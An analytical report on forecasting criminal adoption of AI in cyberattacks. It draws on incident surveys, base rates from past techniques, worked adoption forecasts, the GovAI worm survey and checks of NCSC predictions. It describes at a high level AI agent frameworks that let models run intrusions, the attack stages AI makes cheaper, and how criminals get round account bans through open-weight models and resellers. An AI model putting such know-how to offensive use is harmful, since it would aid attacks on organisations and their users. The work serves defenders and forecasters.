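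Defenders get better models too, but that may not cancel attackers' advantage soon. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. Automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

The most important argument for faster adoption is that AI agents could do much of the work that business email compromise and voice fraud require a person to do for each victim. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters". In November 2026 the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks that use agent frameworks, which let a model operate hacking tools. Developers originally made these frameworks for security testers. The most prominent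 one, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission.

Incident counts rose at the same time. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance companies, most of which reported large increases in breaches in October, many between 30% and 100%. Kroll's incidents rose 72% from a year earlier and Booz Allen Hamilton's rose 27%. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase. Rapid7's total rose 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level.

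The survey doesn't give the number of incidents that involved AI. Some companies also reported requests for help, and a single victim may make several requests when responders are full. If 100 victims each have to call three companies, the industry logs 300 requests. One responder, Sygnia, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June, and some of them probably appear in its competitors' figures. But victims moving between companies can't easily explain increases at most companies at once, so breaches probably did become more common.

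Official confirmations are much rarer. Switzerland reported its first five attacks using AI agents in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure operators.

### Which stages of an attack AI makes cheaper

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main danger is a "cost collapse" in the stages of an attack that used to need scarce experts or months of work. They started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, involving groups from over 20 countries. The users asked for help with tasks such as researching known flaws, writing more persuasive fraud emails and finding sensitive documents in large data stores. The records cover known state-linked groups that used Gemini, so they are weak evidence about ordinary criminals. They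 also show where attackers tried AI without showing whether it helped.

To find out where the costs lie, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the effort needed to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources:

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
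|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malware or exploit | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised computers | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 18% | 5 |

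The SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raises the last stage's share from 11% to 18%.

These shares limit how much AI can lower the total cost of an attack by helping with any one stage. If AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90%, an attack with average costs would become only 32% cheaper. Cutting the cost of reconnaissance by 90% as well would bring the total saving to about half. Reducing the total cost to a tenth would require a 90% saving at every stage, so an agent that can work through all of them matters more than a tool that only writes malware.

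Even that calculation leaves out the costs of negotiating a ransom and laundering the money, because the seven stages end when the attacker has stolen or encrypted the data. The 13 attacks are also among the most damaging on record, and preparing malware is probably a much smaller part of the cost of an ordinary fraud.

### Saxe's case for gradual adoption

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that new capabilities don't produce attacks by themselves. If they did, chatbots would already have caused a flood of online deception, and voice cloning a surge in phone fraud. Both tools are almost free and easy to use, yet attackers have adopted them gradually, as one option among several.

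Saxe, responding to predictions that Mythos would cause an explosion of attacks, expects new exploits to spread even more slowly than cloned voices. Using an exploit against a real target takes more skill and infrastructure than expanding a phishing business. Most attackers can also get what they want through simple phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws, so a shortage of new exploits isn't holding them back.

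A reader replied that losses reported to the FBI had risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year. But complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of the 2025 total. Even if all of those losses were new since 2020, they would make up about 5% of the increase, though the count misses victims who didn't notice that AI was used.

Saxe's argument is also about the number of attacks, while dominance depends on the share that use AI. If a spammer who sends a million emails a month starts writing them all with AI, the AI share of those emails rises from 0% to 100% but the number stays the same. AI could therefore become dominant in a type of crime even if Saxe is right that it won't cause a flood of attacks.

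The events of autumn 2026 support one part of Saxe's argument and weaken the other. According to the NCSC, attackers using agent frameworks exploited no new kinds of weakness, so a lack of new exploits was not the obstacle. Attacks rose anyway, apparently because an agent can search a whole network with little effort and find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected connection that people might have missed for years. Saxe's reasoning applies better to attackers who already had enough exploits than to those who lacked the time to use them.

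### Moving the money and banning accounts

AI does little to help criminals get paid. A fraud gang still needs bank accounts that can receive stolen money, and Sundriyal and colleagues found that criminals rarely mention AI when they discuss extracting the proceeds.

Ransomware gangs can have a similar problem. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters about an American company that agreed to pay a ransom in October, and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a gang can break into more companies than its members can negotiate with. AI's share of intrusions could then rise quickly while its share of criminals' income lagged. A chatbot could take over the negotiations, so this limit may not last as long as the shortage of bank accounts.

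AI companies can also ban criminals' accounts, whereas nobody could cut off earlier attackers' access to scripting languages. If most criminals depended on a few AI providers, those companies could limit misuse much as Microsoft limited QR phishing.

Open-weight models weaken that power because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the recent attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller provides access to a company's model through someone else's account, so if that account is banned, the criminal may just buy access through another. The security writer Bruce Schneier writes that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published Mythos results with smaller, cheaper models. Providers can still delay access to their most capable systems.

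### AI as an ingredient of many techniques

Another objection is that AI is an input to many attack techniques, as email and scripting were, rather than a technique itself. Email carried business email compromise, QR codes and malicious macros, and each spread at its own rate and had its own upper limit. A single curve for "email misuse" would have hidden these differences. The claim in CBS News that AI is "linked to" 84% of ransomware attacks has the same problem. Once ordinary office software includes AI, almost every attack will involve it somewhere, and the figure will approach 100% without showing what has changed.

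*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, shows what forecasters gain by separating levels of AI involvement. It lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. In 197 of them AI assisted a person, in 67 it was semi-autonomous, and in 25 it ran on its own. The next table combines the last two groups:

| Year | All reported incidents | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work |
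|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 |

The total number of incidents slightly more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. Incidents in which AI assisted a person rose by 46%, while those in which AI did attack work itself rose sixfold. A forecaster who had only the total would have overestimated growth in the first category and badly underestimated it in the second.

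The tracker leaves out attacks without AI, so it can't be used to estimate AI's share of all attacks. It also counts only published reports, so it may overrepresent attacks by AI agents if journalists find them more newsworthy than attacks in which a chatbot fixed some code. Forecasters need to separate attacks by technique as well as by AI's level of involvement, because the "assisted" group includes both the fake video call at Arup and malware that a model helped to write.

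Splitting the data into separate cases doesn't make those cases independent. One new AI model can improve phishing, malware and intrusions on the same day. Suppose that each of ten AI techniques has a 30% chance of becoming dominant. The chance that none does is about 3% if the outcomes are independent, but 70% if all ten depend entirely on the same advance. Some past techniques also had a common cause, such as Bitcoin, but rarely one as broad as a new AI model.

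AI could also affect crime in ways that counting AI use would miss. Hughes and colleagues suggest that its most important effect may be to put skilled developers out of work and push some of them into cybercrime.

### Attackers' choices in risk assessment

Capability tests don't measure whether attackers would choose to use a model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) includes that choice in an ordinary risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and harm. How often attackers misuse a model depends partly on its reliability, which tests can estimate. It also depends on whether the model cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, takes little skill to use and helps them evade defences. The harm depends on who uses the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

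Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried the method on chatbots as hacking assistants. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask, phrased to hide any bad intent. Three leading models of the time answered 90–99% of them and got 33–55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the models mostly helped people with existing skills use known techniques a little faster. They warned that freely available tools for automating the work after a break-in would be much more dangerous. The agent frameworks of 2026 come close to being such tools.

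Their assessment of phishing was less convincing. They judged use of AI-written emails to be low, partly because reported phishing had not surged after ChatGPT's release, even though such emails seemed to meet all four conditions for adoption. The APWG's count had fallen sharply in 2023 when a free domain-name service closed, which suggests that writing emails wasn't the main limit on the number of attacks. But this doesn't show that few attackers used AI, since AI can replace human writing without increasing the total.

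*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the problem into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility means that a system can do the harmful task. Performance means how well and how cheaply it does so compared with the attacker's alternatives. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions adds little if a web search finds the same ones. Observed use covers who misuses the system in practice, for what and how often. Rowhammer was clearly plausible, but criminals didn't adopt it because it performed too poorly compared with simpler attacks.

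Evidence of use can also mislead. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the cases investigators detect may differ systematically from those they miss, so collecting more of the same reports can make the bias worse. Open-weight models also make use harder to track. If 60 of 100 criminals who use Claude switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic sees 60% fewer of them, even though criminal use of AI hasn't fallen.

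They also warn against projecting today's use onto future systems, because people who ignored one generation of tools may adopt the next. This weakens Saxe's comparison, since the slow uptake of voice cloning may be a poor guide to how quickly attackers will adopt agents that can also make the calls. But their framework mainly covers people who use AI and gives less guidance on attacks run by AI.

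Neither framework produces a probability. To estimate how likely good performance is to lead to wide use, a forecaster can start with the base rate from past techniques and adjust it for costs, skills and defences.

### What carries over best and worst

The speed of adoption after a technique takes off is probably the part of the historical pattern that carries over best to AI, as long as the AI tool fits into an existing criminal business. Ransomware groups added the threat to leak stolen data to their existing operations, and they can do the same with an AI agent that navigates a network.

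Most of the AI measurements so far are also within the historical range. AI-written spam has a 10–90 time of roughly 18 to 27 months, compared with 14 to 19 months for the leak threat. In the incident tracker, the log-odds that AI did attack work rose by about 1.5 per year, which is between 0.35 for business email compromise and 2.7 for the leak threat. This comparison is rough because the tracker's denominator contains only AI incidents. The December 2025 jump in Hoxhunt's data was far faster, but a few shared templates could explain it.

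The historical record is a poor guide to when AI misuse will take off. Past techniques took anywhere from a few weeks to 24 years to take off, and the trigger was different each time. For AI, a new model or a free framework can remove an obstacle with little warning. In some datasets, such as Barracuda's spam data, AI use had already taken off before anyone could use the historical record to predict it.

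The ceilings earlier techniques reached may be an even poorer guide to AI's. When phishers go back from QR codes to ordinary links, the QR codes' share of attacks falls, but AI's share stays the same if AI writes both kinds of email. AI-written and AI-assisted attacks could therefore reach higher ceilings than most earlier techniques did. AI-run intrusions are more exposed to a common defence because, according to the NCSC, current agent frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. It warns, though, that future ones may be built to prioritise stealth.

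## Turning the base rates into a forecast

Past techniques can supply starting values for a forecast of AI misuse if the forecast question has a definite answer. The forecaster then separately estimates whether the technique will take off, how fast it will spread and how high its share can go.

### Writing a question that can be settled

"Will AI dominate phishing by 2027?" has no definite answer. KnowBe4's figure of 82.6% would have resolved it as yes in early 2025, but Hoxhunt put the share of emails written entirely by AI below 5% at about the same time. A usable question specifies the technique, the level of AI involvement, the denominator, the threshold and the date. One example is whether AI will have written more than half of the business email compromise (BEC) messages that Barracuda detects in December 2026, according to the detector that Hao and colleagues calibrated on old emails.

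Nobody can answer that question unless Barracuda repeats the measurement. Forecasters often have to choose between the quantity they care about and one that somebody will publish. The FBI publishes its figures every year, so a question about the share of BEC complaints that mention AI is more likely to get an answer, but that share depends on whether victims suspect that AI was used.

### The chance of takeoff

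If a technique takes off at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it does so within T years is

1 − e^(−λT)

The term e^(−λT) is the chance that no takeoff happens within time T. To estimate λ, divide the number of takeoffs by the total time that techniques were known but little used. If that total is 100 years across all techniques and 10 of them took off, λ is 0.1 per year, and the chance of takeoff within three years is 26%.

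The formula's weakest assumption is that the rate is constant, because past waits often ended when something specific changed, such as the arrival of Bitcoin or Coinhive. A forecaster can raise λ when a likely trigger appears. At a constant rate of 0.1 per year, the chance of takeoff within two years is 18%. If a free tool raises the rate to 1 per year after the first year, the two-year chance is 67%.

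A technique that takes off still needs time to become dominant. If its ceiling is 100%, climbing from 5% (log-odds of −2.94) to 50% (log-odds of zero) takes 2.94/k, or about 13 months at the leak threat's slope. The probability of dominance by a given date is therefore the probability that takeoff comes early enough, multiplied by the probability that the ceiling is above 50%. The historical starting point for the second probability is 31%, with an interval from 6% to 65%.

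### First example: AI-written business email compromise

AI wrote at least 14% of the BEC messages in Barracuda's data in April 2025, so this technique had already passed 5%, and only how fast its share will grow and where it will level off are uncertain. The log-odds of 14% are −1.82. If they rose by 0.69 per quarter, as the leak threat's did, they would reach zero, a 50% share, after 1.82/0.69 = 2.6 quarters, or about eight months, in December 2025.

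The leak threat may be a poor model for AI-written BEC, because a few ransomware brands could spread it through much of their market. Barracuda found that AI use was growing "much more slowly" in BEC than in spam. The forecast could instead use the slope for AI-written BEC itself, but that slope depends on the share assumed for November 2022, or on whether the measurement starts from the July 2023 spike.

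The ceiling could also be low. QR phishing levelled off at about 12%, which AI-written BEC has already passed, so the last row of this table uses 20%:

| Slope | Ceiling | AI's share passes half | Share in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak threat's | 100% | December 2025 | 94% |
| BEC's own, from 0.1% in November 2022 | 100% | February 2026 | 85% |
| BEC's own, from 1% in November 2022 | 100% | November 2026 | 53% |
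| BEC's own, from the July 2023 spike | 100% | August 2033 | 19% |
| BEC's own, from 1% in November 2022 | 20% | Never | 19% |

The first two curves should have passed 50% by early 2026, but no comparable later measurement seems to exist. In February 2026, Barracuda (2026) was still citing its April 2025 findings. Hoxhunt's 56% for December 2025 matches the date of the fastest curve, but it doesn't confirm the curve because it covers all kinds of reported phishing and counts any sign of AI.

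To get a single probability, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each curve. If each of the five gets 20%, the chance that AI's share passes half by December 2026 is 60%, because three of the curves pass half by then. One of the three does so only in November, so an October deadline would reduce the chance to 40%.

Other weights are just as defensible. A forecaster who relies on the base rate would put 69% on the low ceiling and split the remaining 31% equally among the other four curves, which lowers the chance to 23%. Another might expect BEC to follow spam, where AI's share has already passed half. AI-personalised emails nearly tripled the click rate in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which is some reason to expect a high ceiling. If this second forecaster puts 10% on the low ceiling, 15% on the slowest curve and 25% on each of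 the others, the chance is 75%.

The same evidence therefore supports forecasts from 23% to 75%. Averaging the curves hides this disagreement. With equal weights, the average share in December 2026 is 54%, which looks like a prediction of a narrow majority, but only one curve is close to that figure.

The starting share of 14% is a minimum. If the true share was 20%, the middle curve passes 50% in May 2026 instead of November.

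A new measurement would improve the forecast more than better weights on the curves would. A result near 90% would rule out the two slow curves, and one near 19% would rule out the three fast ones but leave unclear whether AI's share was still climbing slowly or had stopped.

### Second example: AI-run intrusions

This section estimates how likely AI is to run more than half of the intrusions that a named incident-response company investigates by the end of 2029, three years away. The estimate has no known starting point because nobody has a reliable figure for the share of intrusions that AI runs. It assumes that the company can tell which intrusions AI ran.

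The table combines assumptions about the slope, the chance of a high ceiling, and the takeoff rate. The slopes come from the public tracker of AI incidents (1.5 per year) and the leak threat (2.76 per year). The chances of a high ceiling are the base rate for broad sets of attacks, the base rate for any stated set, and the upper end of the interval for that second rate. The takeoff rates are guesses.

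| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff rate per year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average wait for takeoff | 10 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Time from 5% to 50% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Chance that takeoff comes early enough | 10% | 40% | 98% |
| Chance that the ceiling is above 50% | 6% | 31% | 65% |
| Chance of dominance by the end of 2029 | 0.6% | 13% | 64% |

The highest result is about a hundred times the lowest, and no single assumption accounts for the gap. Starting from the middle column, raising only the takeoff rate to 2 gives 27%, and raising only the chance of a high ceiling to 65% gives 26%. BEC itself spread much more slowly, with a slope of 0.35 per year in complaints to the FBI. At that slope, going from 5% to 50% would take 2.94/0.35 = 8.4 years, and the chance that AI-run intrusions take off and become dominant by the end of 2029 would be practically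 zero.

The share may also have passed 5% already without responders noticing, in which case the middle estimate rises to 31%. The forecast should include the range as well as the 13%, because giving only the 13% would hide how little is known.

### Worms and the GovAI survey

The published forecast that makes the most use of base rates concerns computer worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written at the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine worms that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that their main examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017.

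Their history covers 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017. Individual hackers released or probably released eight of them. One of these, ILOVEYOU, took one person an estimated two weeks and infected about 50 million systems. Thirteen of the 17 appeared by the end of 2004. After that, better filtering and patching made worms much harder to create. WannaCry and NotPetya probably required at least a year of work by someone with the skills of a state hacker.

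Halstead and Righetti count two worms that caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, a rate of about 13% per year. But both used exploits that leaked from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, and both appeared within two months of the leak. Counting them as one event halves the rate to about 6%. The years before 2005 would give a rate of more than two major worms a year, though most of those did not destroy data. The choice of period affects the estimate far more than how the worms are counted, and AI could bring back the earlier conditions if it restored individuals' ability to write worms.

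GovAI also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write "elite exploits" with three months of full-time work. Such exploits spread without any action by the user, give extensive control of a computer and work on widely used software. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Those figures are 3.5 and 3 times the same groups' estimates without further AI progress, so those estimates were about 12% and 5%.

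The experts' 41% estimate assumes that AI has the ability, so it is not their overall estimate for 2026. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has the ability, and uses 12% for the case where it doesn't, the overall chance is 0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 12%, or about 18%.

The sample was small, with 13 superforecasters and 8 experts in the first wave and only 4 experts in the second. Respondents' other answers also fit the historical record poorly. The median expert expected worms to cause $15 billion of damage in 2026 even if AI did not improve, and the median superforecaster expected $10 billion. The historical average is about $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti found these estimates implausible.

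### Capability forecasts and risk models

The AI 2027 project, which describes a scenario of very rapid AI progress, forecast hacking ability rather than crime. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) fitted a logistic curve to scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions. The forecast scores for the best AI model inside a leading company were 40% in December 2024, 80% a year later and 100% in December 2026.

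Dean then converted the scores into a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. The hardest Cybench problem took the fastest human team 25 hours. Dean divided this by five, because competition problems are easier than real hacking, and got a horizon of 5 hours for December 2026. The forecast of 200,000 hours by December 2027 depends on the scenario's assumption that AI will speed up AI research a thousandfold. Even if these figures proved right, a forecaster would still have to estimate how many criminals would use the ability.

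SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, tried to make that link in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine experts estimated how these factors would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks, but only for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The estimates for the other attacks came from language models simulating experts.

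AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. Human experts and language models both assessed one ransomware model, and the experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Expected damage fell in the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the language models gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues warn against treating any of the results as a forecast.

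Because such models multiply their factors, small errors compound. If an expert overestimates each of the four factors by 30%, the expected damage comes out almost three times too high. Halstead and Righetti therefore prefer simpler models, citing evidence that these forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), however, argues that early models of AI risk must rely heavily on expert judgement because there are few precedents. That argument is more convincing for the damage from an unprecedented attack than for the speed at which criminals copy one another, which researchers have measured several times.

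### Forecasts that have come due

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made the most predictions that can already be checked against events. In January 2024 it predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, is more specific. The report draws on classified intelligence and expresses likelihood in standard terms such as "unlikely" and "highly likely", each standing for a range of probabilities.

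| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Names on ransomware leak sites more than doubled from early 2024 to early 2026, but payments were roughly flat | Volume probably rose, but AI's part is unknown |
| NCSC, 2025: AI will shorten the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation | VulnCheck's median fell from 120 to 80 days, but exploitation by the day of publication became less common | Partly right, with AI's part unknown |
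| NCSC, 2025: criminals will highly likely try to offer AI hacking tools as a service | Illegal resellers offer access to AI models, and EvilTokens rents out AI-enabled phishing | Right |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | The public tracker lists 25 attacks in which AI ran on its own | Unsettled |
| Dean: 80% on Cybench in December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% in autumn 2025 | Plausible |
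| GovAI's respondents: AI reaches the elite-exploit threshold around 2030 | Mythos made large advances in early 2026 | Probably too late |

The 2024 prediction was hard to get wrong because attacks were already rising and the NCSC did not specify how much of the increase had to come from AI. The judgement on automated attacks is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong, but the NCSC didn't define "advanced". If the word covers any attack that AI carried out alone, the prediction has arguably already failed. It may still hold if "advanced" means a campaign against a well-defended target, since people still made key decisions in the best-documented case, the 2025 espionage campaign.

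The Cybench scores differ by less than they seem to. Dean allowed ten attempts at each problem, while the 55% that Murray and colleagues cite is for a single attempt. A model that always solves half the problems, and has a one-in-ten chance per attempt on the rest, would score 55% with one attempt and 83% with ten. Dean also forecast the score of the best internal model, which could be ahead of any public one.

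Before Mythos appeared, GovAI's respondents estimated when the threshold would be met. Their median estimates are 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters in the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 in a later chapter. In one test on known Firefox flaws, an earlier Claude model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They don't think the threshold has been met, because nobody had released a Mythos-level model without strong safeguards when they wrote.

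The survey's 41% estimate for 2026 may never be properly scored, because it was conditional on a study at the end of 2025 showing that AI had already given hackers this ability, and that did not happen. The lower estimates have the same problem, because they assumed no further progress in AI, and AI has since progressed.

### Warning signs and false alarms

Some events that tended to come before a technique spread also came before other techniques faded. Such an event is a useful sign only if it occurs more often before techniques that spread than before those that fade. If a technique has a 20% chance of spreading, and a sign appears before 80% of techniques that spread and 40% of those that fade, seeing the sign raises the chance to only 33%.

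| Warning sign | When it worked | False alarm | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals package the technique for sale or rent | Ransomware rental, Coinhive | WormGPT | The leak threat, ClickFix |
| Unrelated groups copy it | The leak threat | OneNote files, which dozens of groups adopted shortly before Microsoft restricted them | Techniques that spread through one supplier |
| A rival route closes | Container files after the macro block | Other browser miners after Coinhive closed | Most of the other cases |
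| Its share passes 5% in two independent datasets | Reflection off time servers, ClickFix | Both, as signs of lasting growth | The leak threat, which had only Coveware's data |

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) predicts that criminal services will package AI-run attacks, selling ready-made agent workflows within 18 to 36 months, but it gives no probability. Advertisements alone would be weak evidence that this has happened, as WormGPT showed. Repeat customers, updates and competing sellers would be stronger evidence because they are harder to fake.

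Copying among criminals is better evidence of how fast a technique will spread than of how common it will eventually become. Criminals copied both the threat to leak stolen data and the use of malicious OneNote files within months, but only the leak threat became dominant. A forecaster who sees rapid copying should therefore ask whether one company could stop the technique with an update.

When a competing technique stops working, criminals will probably switch to another, but it is hard to predict which one, as their search for a replacement for macros showed.

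The 5% test is the strictest, and QR phishing would probably have failed it. A technique that passes has taken off, but it may not become dominant. For example, attacks reflected off time servers passed in both Arbor's and Prolexic's data, but their share soon fell by almost half. The two datasets also need to be independent, unlike Anthropic's figures and the Verizon figures that drew on them.

These records come from famous cases, so they probably understate the number of false alarms.

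For AI-run intrusions, two of the signs had partly appeared by late 2026. Agent frameworks and illegal access to AI models were being offered, and attacks in several countries suggest that more than one group was using the frameworks. No major rival route had closed, and no dataset showed a share of 5%. The two partial signs are a reason to raise the takeoff rate in the second example, but not the ceiling. The rate might go from 0.5 to 2 per year, which would raise the middle estimate from 13% to 27%.
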